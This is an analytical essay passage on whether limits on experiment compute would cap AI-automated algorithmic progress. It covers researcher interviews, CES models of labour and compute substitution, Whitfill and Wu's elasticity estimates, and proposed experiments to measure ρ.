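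Forethought asked five researchers to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each person and thought 30 times as fast. In this scenario, compute would keep growing at its recent rate, with enough extra to run the copies. Forethought summarised their answers as a speed-up of between 2 and 20 times. The table shows the speed-up calculated from each researcher's answers, which is the years progress would normally take divided by the years it would take with automation.

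| Researcher | Speed-up of overall progress | Expected gain from using smaller experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 for the next 3 years of progress, 2 to 2.5 for the next 10 | 5% |
| 2 | 3.3 for the next 5 years | More than from removing all bugs (1.5 to 2 times) |
| 3 | 20 for the next 60 years | 10 times |
| 4 | 10 for the next 3 years, 2.5 to 3.3 for the next 10 | "massively speeds things up" |
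| 5 | 3 for the next 3 years, 5 to 10 for the next 10 | 15% to 20% |

Only one person gave the figure of 20, and the lowest answer was below 2. The two researchers who expected the most from small experiments also gave the two highest speed-ups. Five people are too few to establish a pattern, but these answers are what one would expect if the researchers disagreed mainly about how well small experiments can replace large ones.

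They also disagreed about how much research would gain from better judgment. One thought that people already choose experiments well and that noise in the results limits how much better anyone could get. Another thought that a few experiments provide most of the value, so an AI that found more of those could speed up research a lot. They were more pessimistic about speeding up large experiments than small ones. Small experiments mostly take as long as their code takes to write, and AI can shorten that time. Large ones already lose little time to bugs because researchers first test the code at small scale.

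The interviews took place before AI agents could do much research, and the interviewees gave wide margins of error. Forethought considers the interviewees most representative of researchers who expect fairly rapid progress. Their answers may also be biased by a hope that compute will be a bottleneck. One researcher was glad that others expected this, because the idea of runaway progress through software alone "just sounds terrifying".

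If METR's estimate is right, Anthropic had reached the bottom of Forethought's range by October 2026, while people still chose most of the experiments. The lowest answers, such as a speed-up of 1.5 over the next three years of progress with full automation, now look too cautious. Researcher 1 could reply that Anthropic's compute for experiments may have grown faster than the scenario assumed, and that AI helps most on tasks with clear answers.

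## Economic models of how far checking limits the pace

Suppose a company can afford 240 confirmation runs a year, and one in 20 of the ideas it tests is a real improvement. It then gets 12 improvements a year. If automated researchers could choose ideas perfectly, all 240 runs would succeed and progress would be 20 times as fast. Any further speed-up would need cheaper runs, or ideas that each bring a larger gain.

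Progress per year is roughly

*h* × (*B*/*c*) × *g*

where *h* is the hit rate, *B* is the compute available for confirmation, *c* is the compute that one confirmation takes, and *g* is the average gain from a real improvement. The table shows how many times faster than today the company would progress at different hit rates and costs.

| Hit rate | Same cost per confirmation | Half the cost | A tenth of the cost |
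|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (today) | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| 10% | 2 | 4 | 20 |
| 25% | 5 | 10 | 50 |
| 100% | 20 | 40 | 200 |

Better selection can speed up progress by a factor of at most 1/*h*, where *h* is the hit rate, so a company that already chooses well has less to gain. At a hit rate of one in two, perfect judgment would double the pace. AI companies don't publish their hit rates, but the re-tests of published architecture changes suggest a rate of about one in ten, which would limit the speedup to a factor of ten.

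The table also assumes that better selection takes no compute, but screening runs use the same chips as confirmation runs. If the company raised its hit rate from 5% to 25% by increasing screening's share of experiment compute from 20% to 60%, it could run only half as many confirmations. Its progress would be 2.5 times as fast instead of five times.

Perfect judgment would help more if researchers could also recognise the largest gains in advance. Suppose nine in ten real improvements speed up training by 1% and the tenth speeds it up by 10%. The average is 1.9%, so confirming only the large ones would make progress about five times faster than confirming real improvements of any size. But only one idea in 200 would be both real and large, so the company would need 48,000 ideas a year to fill its 240 runs. Agents that produce ideas very cheaply would then be valuable even though confirmation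 capacity is fixed.

### Labour, compute and ρ

Economists describe the same limit without counting ideas. In the model that Tom Davidson of Forethought examined in 2025, the pace of algorithmic progress *Y* depends on compute for experiments, *K*, and on cognitive labour, *L*, which is the thinking that people and AI systems do:

*Y* = [α*K*^ρ + (1 − α)*L*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

*K*, *L* and *Y* are measured relative to today, so all three equal 1 now. The weight α is how much compute matters compared with labour, and Davidson sets it to 0.5. The parameter ρ (not a correlation here) is how easily one input can replace the other. At ρ = 1, the inputs are perfect substitutes and add up. As ρ approaches 0, the formula becomes *K*^α × *L*^(1 − α), so extra labour always helps but each addition helps less. Below 0, the inputs are complements, and a fixed supply of one limits what the other can achieve.

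If ρ = −0.2 and compute stays at 1, the labour term *L*^ρ is 1/*L*^0.2, which falls to 0.25 when labour grows 1,000-fold and to 0.06 when it grows a million-fold. The sum in the brackets falls from 1 towards 0.5 but never below it. Since 1/ρ is −5, output cannot exceed 0.5^(−5) = 32. However many automated researchers the company adds, and however clever they are, progress cannot be more than about 30 times as fast as today. The general formula for the ceiling is α^(1/ρ).

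| ρ | Speed-up with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With 1 million times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | None |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Davidson thinks it matters little whether ρ is −0.2 or 0 until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. The difference is small for the first tenfold increase, but at 1,000-fold the speed-up is already three times as large with ρ = 0 as with ρ = −0.2.

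The ceiling also depends heavily on α. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. A company that minimizes its costs should spend on each input in proportion to its weight, which would make α about two thirds. The ceiling at ρ = −0.2 would then be 1.5^5, or 7.6, instead of 32.

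If α is 0.5 and extra labour only chooses ideas, the company with a hit rate of one in 20 has the same ceiling as a laboratory with ρ = −0.23. Perfect selection and runs that cost 40% less would take the company past 32, the ceiling for a laboratory with ρ = −0.2. Anyone who expects AI to do both must therefore think that ρ is above −0.2 or that α is below 0.5.

### Where estimates of ρ come from

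Epoch AI argued that progress through software alone could soon run into a shortage of compute. As an example, it gave an estimate of ρ for US manufacturing plants of about −0.4, which implies a ceiling of about 6. Davidson reports that estimates for other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which implies ceilings from about 2 to about 100.

Davidson gives several reasons why AI research may have a higher ρ. The estimates typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas automation could multiply cognitive labour by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. In a survey he cites of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best employee rather than its median one. Estimates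 over longer periods also tend to be higher, perhaps because firms reorganise to make better use of whichever input is plentiful. He suggests that with fast-thinking AI systems, reorganising could take days or weeks instead of years.

Davidson puts ρ between −0.2 and 0, mainly because he finds lower ceilings implausible. He thinks unlimited superintelligent labour could surely speed up progress more than tenfold, and probably more than thirtyfold. Because the figure of 30 rests partly on this assumption, it isn't independent evidence of how fast progress could become. He acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

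Forethought interviewed researchers about a company with 900 times its normal supply of thinking. With that much labour, the formula gives a speed-up of 30 if ρ is 0, 10 if it is −0.2 and 5 if it is −0.4. The researchers' answers ranged from 1.5 to 20, so they are compatible with almost any value in the table.

### Whitfill and Wu's two answers

Manufacturing may be a poor guide to AI research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the relationship at AI companies. They used 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

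They assumed that each company buys the cheapest mix of people and compute for the amount of research it wants to do. If so, the mix should respond to prices in this way:

ln(*K*/*H*) = ε × ln(*w*/*r*) + constant

Here *K* is research compute, *H* is the number of employees, *w* is the average wage and *r* is the price of compute. The elasticity of substitution, ε, equals 1/(1 − ρ). If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages, the company uses ε% more compute per employee. When ε is above 1, compute replaces people readily enough that its share of spending rises as it gets cheaper, and when ε is below 1, that share falls.

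Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the decade, and companies moved their spending towards it. Whitfill and Wu estimated ε at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. This corresponds to a ρ of about 0.6, so labour and compute would be substitutes and a fixed supply of compute would impose no ceiling.

They then measured compute by how many experiments near the size of a frontier training run a company could afford. Such an experiment costs the price of compute multiplied by the size of the frontier run. Frontier runs grew faster than compute got cheaper, so these experiments became more expensive relative to researchers. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on the experiments, as one would expect if researchers could not easily replace them. With this measure, the estimate of ε was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in the model,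 but the estimate is well within the margin of error of zero, where extra labour would add nothing without extra experiments.

| Data | ε with total research compute | ε with frontier-sized experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

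Whitfill and Wu say the pattern is similar in every case. However, with the different compute prices, even the first version gives a value slightly below 1, which would make labour and compute weak complements. With a standard error of 0.10, the estimate is also consistent with ρ = 0.

The data on research compute are the weakest part of the study. Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. As they point out, this assumes that the number of frontier-sized experiments a company could run never changed. It also puts training compute on both sides of the second equation, which partly explains why that equation accounts for 98% of the variation. A wrong ratio would not affect the estimates if it stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

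### How large a confirmation run has to be

The two versions make different assumptions about how large a run must be to confirm a gain. The first assumes that a fixed amount of compute is enough. If a run of 10^22 FLOPs was enough to test an optimizer when the largest runs took 10^24, it is still enough when they take 10^26. As chips get cheaper, a company can therefore test more ideas every year.

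In the second version, a confirmation run must be a fixed fraction of a frontier-scale run. Whitfill and Wu allow for extrapolation, so the fraction could be a thousandth, but a frontier run 100 times larger would still need confirmation runs 100 times larger. If companies learned to extrapolate from ever smaller fractions, this version would exaggerate the bottleneck. Whitfill and Wu say it isn't obvious which version is correct.

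The truth may lie between the two versions. Suppose the necessary size grows in proportion to *T*^θ, where *T* is the compute of a frontier run. Then θ is 0 in the first version and 1 in the second. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that each year the world's AI computing capacity grows 3.3-fold and the compute of the largest training runs grows four- to fivefold. If a company's research compute grows as fast as world capacity and its frontier runs grow 4.5-fold, its confirmation capacity changes as follows.

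| θ | Confirmations after one year, relative to today | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3 | 391 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 9 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Confirmation capacity shrinks whenever θ is above about 0.8. θ probably depends on the kind of change. It would be close to 0 for faster code but may be much higher for scale-dependent improvements. This puts in economic terms the question Josephson considers central, which is whether the most important gains carry over from small models to large ones.

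Over the past ten years, near-frontier experiments became scarcer without an obvious slowdown in progress. This gives some support to a low θ, though growth in the number of researchers may have hidden a slowdown. A company that already extrapolates from small runs may also be unable to keep shrinking them.

### Whether progress pays for the next round of checking

Davidson also argues that the model holds the wrong thing fixed, because more efficient algorithms let a company run more experiments on the same chips. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, this benefit disappears because a better algorithm makes both the frontier model and the experiments more efficient, so the number of frontier-sized experiments stays the same. Who is right depends on how the company uses the saving. Each experiment needs less compute if the company keeps training models of the same capability, but as much as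 before if it builds a more capable model and experiments have to match it.

Progress can depend very heavily on whether more efficient algorithms also reduce the compute needed for experiments. Suppose the company with perfect selection confirms 240 improvements of 1% each in a year, making its algorithms about 11 times as efficient. Suppose also that this uses up the best ideas, and next year's improvements are only 0.5% each. These take four times as many runs to detect, so if each run still needs as much compute, the company can confirm only 60, and efficiency rises by a factor of 1.35. If each run needs only one-eleventh as much compute, it can confirm about 650, and efficiency rises 26-fold.

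A software intelligence explosion is a period in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster without extra hardware. To find out whether one would happen, economists follow the stock of algorithmic progress, *A*, over time. In Whitfill and Wu's version, *A* grows at a rate proportional to

*A*^φ × *F*(*K*, *L*)^λ

where *F* is the production function, φ describes how earlier discoveries affect later ones, and λ is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work. When ideas get harder to find, φ is below 1.

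If labour and compute are complements and compute is fixed, *F* has a ceiling. Progress can then keep accelerating only if φ is above 1, in which case human researchers alone would eventually have caused an explosion. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible. But if each algorithmic gain makes labour and experiments equally more productive, *F* grows in step with *A*, and continued acceleration requires only that φ + λ exceed 1, even if labour and experiments are strong complements.

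*Modeling a Constant-Compute Automated AI R&D Process*, a LessWrong post, argues that ρ describes how inputs combine at one moment, while an explosion depends on how discoveries accumulate. A company might gain little from extra researchers this month and still speed up over the year, because each month's discoveries let it do more with the same compute. The post doesn't predict an explosion, because nobody has yet measured how much algorithmic progress raises the productivity of AI researchers.

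### Better design and the supply of easy gains

Davidson's other main argument is that compute would be a hard limit only if it held back every way of improving AI. A laboratory short of compute could still extrapolate from small runs, design better experiments or improve the software around a finished model. He notes that, in principle, an unlimited number of AI systems could do the arithmetic of a training run themselves, so labour could fully replace compute, though not in practice.

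*PrimeScientist* (2026) gives a small example of better planning replacing experiments. Its agent decides how to divide effort among research directions. On a set of code optimization tasks, it achieved a higher overall reward than a simpler agent, AutoResearch, with fewer attempts. Both had the same budget of 1.5 million tokens, including tokens used for planning. The tasks had clear scores and needed little compute, so we can't infer from the result how many large training runs good planning would save.

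Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking takes few resources, as in making finished models run faster, and least where it takes many, as in designing architectures. Suppose two necessary processes each use half of the compute, and AI improves only the one that is easy to check. Even if that process becomes 100 times as efficient, total compute falls only by a factor of 1.98. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall until AI could also improve the other process. Gains in the easily checked process may also be limited, since code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

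Easy gains also run out because a laboratory can make each discovery only once. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the examples of removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and data. Economic models usually represent this by requiring more research effort for each improvement. Smaller gains also take more runs to confirm. If the typical gain halves and each run uses the same compute, each confirmation takes four times as many runs and brings half as much progress, so a given amount of compute yields an eighth as much progress.

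### Two recent calculations

Some newer models estimate whether AI research is close to accelerating by itself. They treat experiments very differently.

Tadepalli divides research into many tasks and tracks two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks with a given amount of compute. A software intelligence explosion requires both to improve fast enough to make up for the growing difficulty of finding ideas, which means that Tadepalli's measure of this must exceed 1 for each. He estimates 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, and both exceeded 1 in 49% of his 200,000 simulations. He warns that 49% is not a probability, because it depends on ranges that he chose to cover the published evidence.

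Compute in this model only runs AI researchers. Tadepalli states that the model leaves out experiment compute, "one of the biggest potential bottlenecks". Adding a fixed supply of experiments would probably lower the 49%. He also finds that the elasticity of substitution accounts for only 2% of the uncertainty about an explosion. That elasticity measures how well progress on some research tasks makes up for a lack of progress on others, so the result doesn't show that the relationship between labour and experiments matters little.

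Cunningham and colleagues, who count experiments as part of research effort, calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index raised research effort by at least 15%. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain while models gained about 16 points. That is roughly 9% per point, which is probably an overestimate. This rough calculation suggests that acceleration is not yet self-sustaining, although Cunningham and colleagues think the effect per point is growing.

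The cost of checking affects this calculation through the company's budget. In one of their formulas, the gain in research effort per point is γ × *S*, where *S* is the share of research spending that pays for running AI researchers and γ, based on an older study, is between 0.15 and 0.3. To reach a gain of 15% per point, a company would have to spend at least half of its research budget on running AI researchers, or all of it if γ is 0.15. Money spent on experiments or salaries reduces *S*, so this would be hard for a company that uses most of its compute for experiments.

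The formula may be too pessimistic. It treats a better model as equivalent to more copies of a worse one, which undervalues a model that can do research its predecessor could not do at all. The share *S* is also changing quickly. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

### Experiments that could measure ρ

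Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 estimate inconclusive. The most direct remedy they suggest is for AI companies to give research teams random amounts of labour and experiment compute and compare their progress. This would be expensive, so they also propose replacing the human labour with AI labour. It would be cheaper still for companies to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

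The survey would be of little use for estimating ρ. With α = 0.5, doubling labour makes progress 1.41 times as fast if ρ is 0, 1.40 times if it is −0.2 and 1.38 times if it is −0.4, and no manager can judge progress precisely enough to tell these apart. The answers would be more useful for estimating α, which also has a large effect on the ceiling.

Measuring ρ requires a large change in the ratio of labour to compute. Suppose teams with the same resources typically differ in their results by a factor of about 1.6, and α is known to be 0.5. At a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power, distinguishing ρ = 0 from ρ = −0.2 would take about 180 teams with normal labour and 180 with ten times as much. With 100 times as much labour, 12 teams of each kind would be enough. A company could supply that much extra labour with agents, though not with people. It would also have to check the improvements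 that each team reported, or the teams with the most labour might report the most false gains.

As of September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still treated all of these proposals as future work. Even simpler experiments are hard to run well. METR considers it very difficult to estimate accurately how much AI raises researchers' productivity by comparing their work with and without it.

*RSIGym* (2026) describes a test environment in which an experimenter can change an agent's total compute budget and keep everything else fixed. The agent sees its remaining balance and decides how much to spend on producing data, training models and evaluating them. Experimenters could use this to measure how an agent's results grow with compute, but only for experiments small enough to run in the environment.

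Other studies did not assign compute at random. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compared 312 runs in groups that each used the same agent and model. Runs that used more of their compute budget scored higher, with a correlation of 0.55. The extra compute may not have caused the higher scores, because an agent may continue for longer when its search is going well. The correlation almost disappeared among runs that used more than three quarters of the budget. *ResearchGym* (2026) found that agents' gains typically levelled off after about nine hours, and that the agents then spent much of their compute on debugging, retries and near-identical experiments. A low return to compute in such tests may reflect the agents' weaknesses rather than the value of experiments. The comparison of Codex on slower and faster GPUs had the same problem.

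Varying compute would still not show which of Whitfill and Wu's versions is closer to the truth. Cunningham and colleagues note that it is unclear whether larger training runs require more experiment compute. An experiment could test this by giving teams the same compute but different targets. For example, some could try to improve a model that takes 10^22 FLOPs to train, and others a model that takes 10^24. If the teams with the larger model found far fewer improvements that worked at its size, θ would be high. Each confirmation at the larger size would cost about $2.2 million, so few organisations outside the largest AI companies could afford the experiment.
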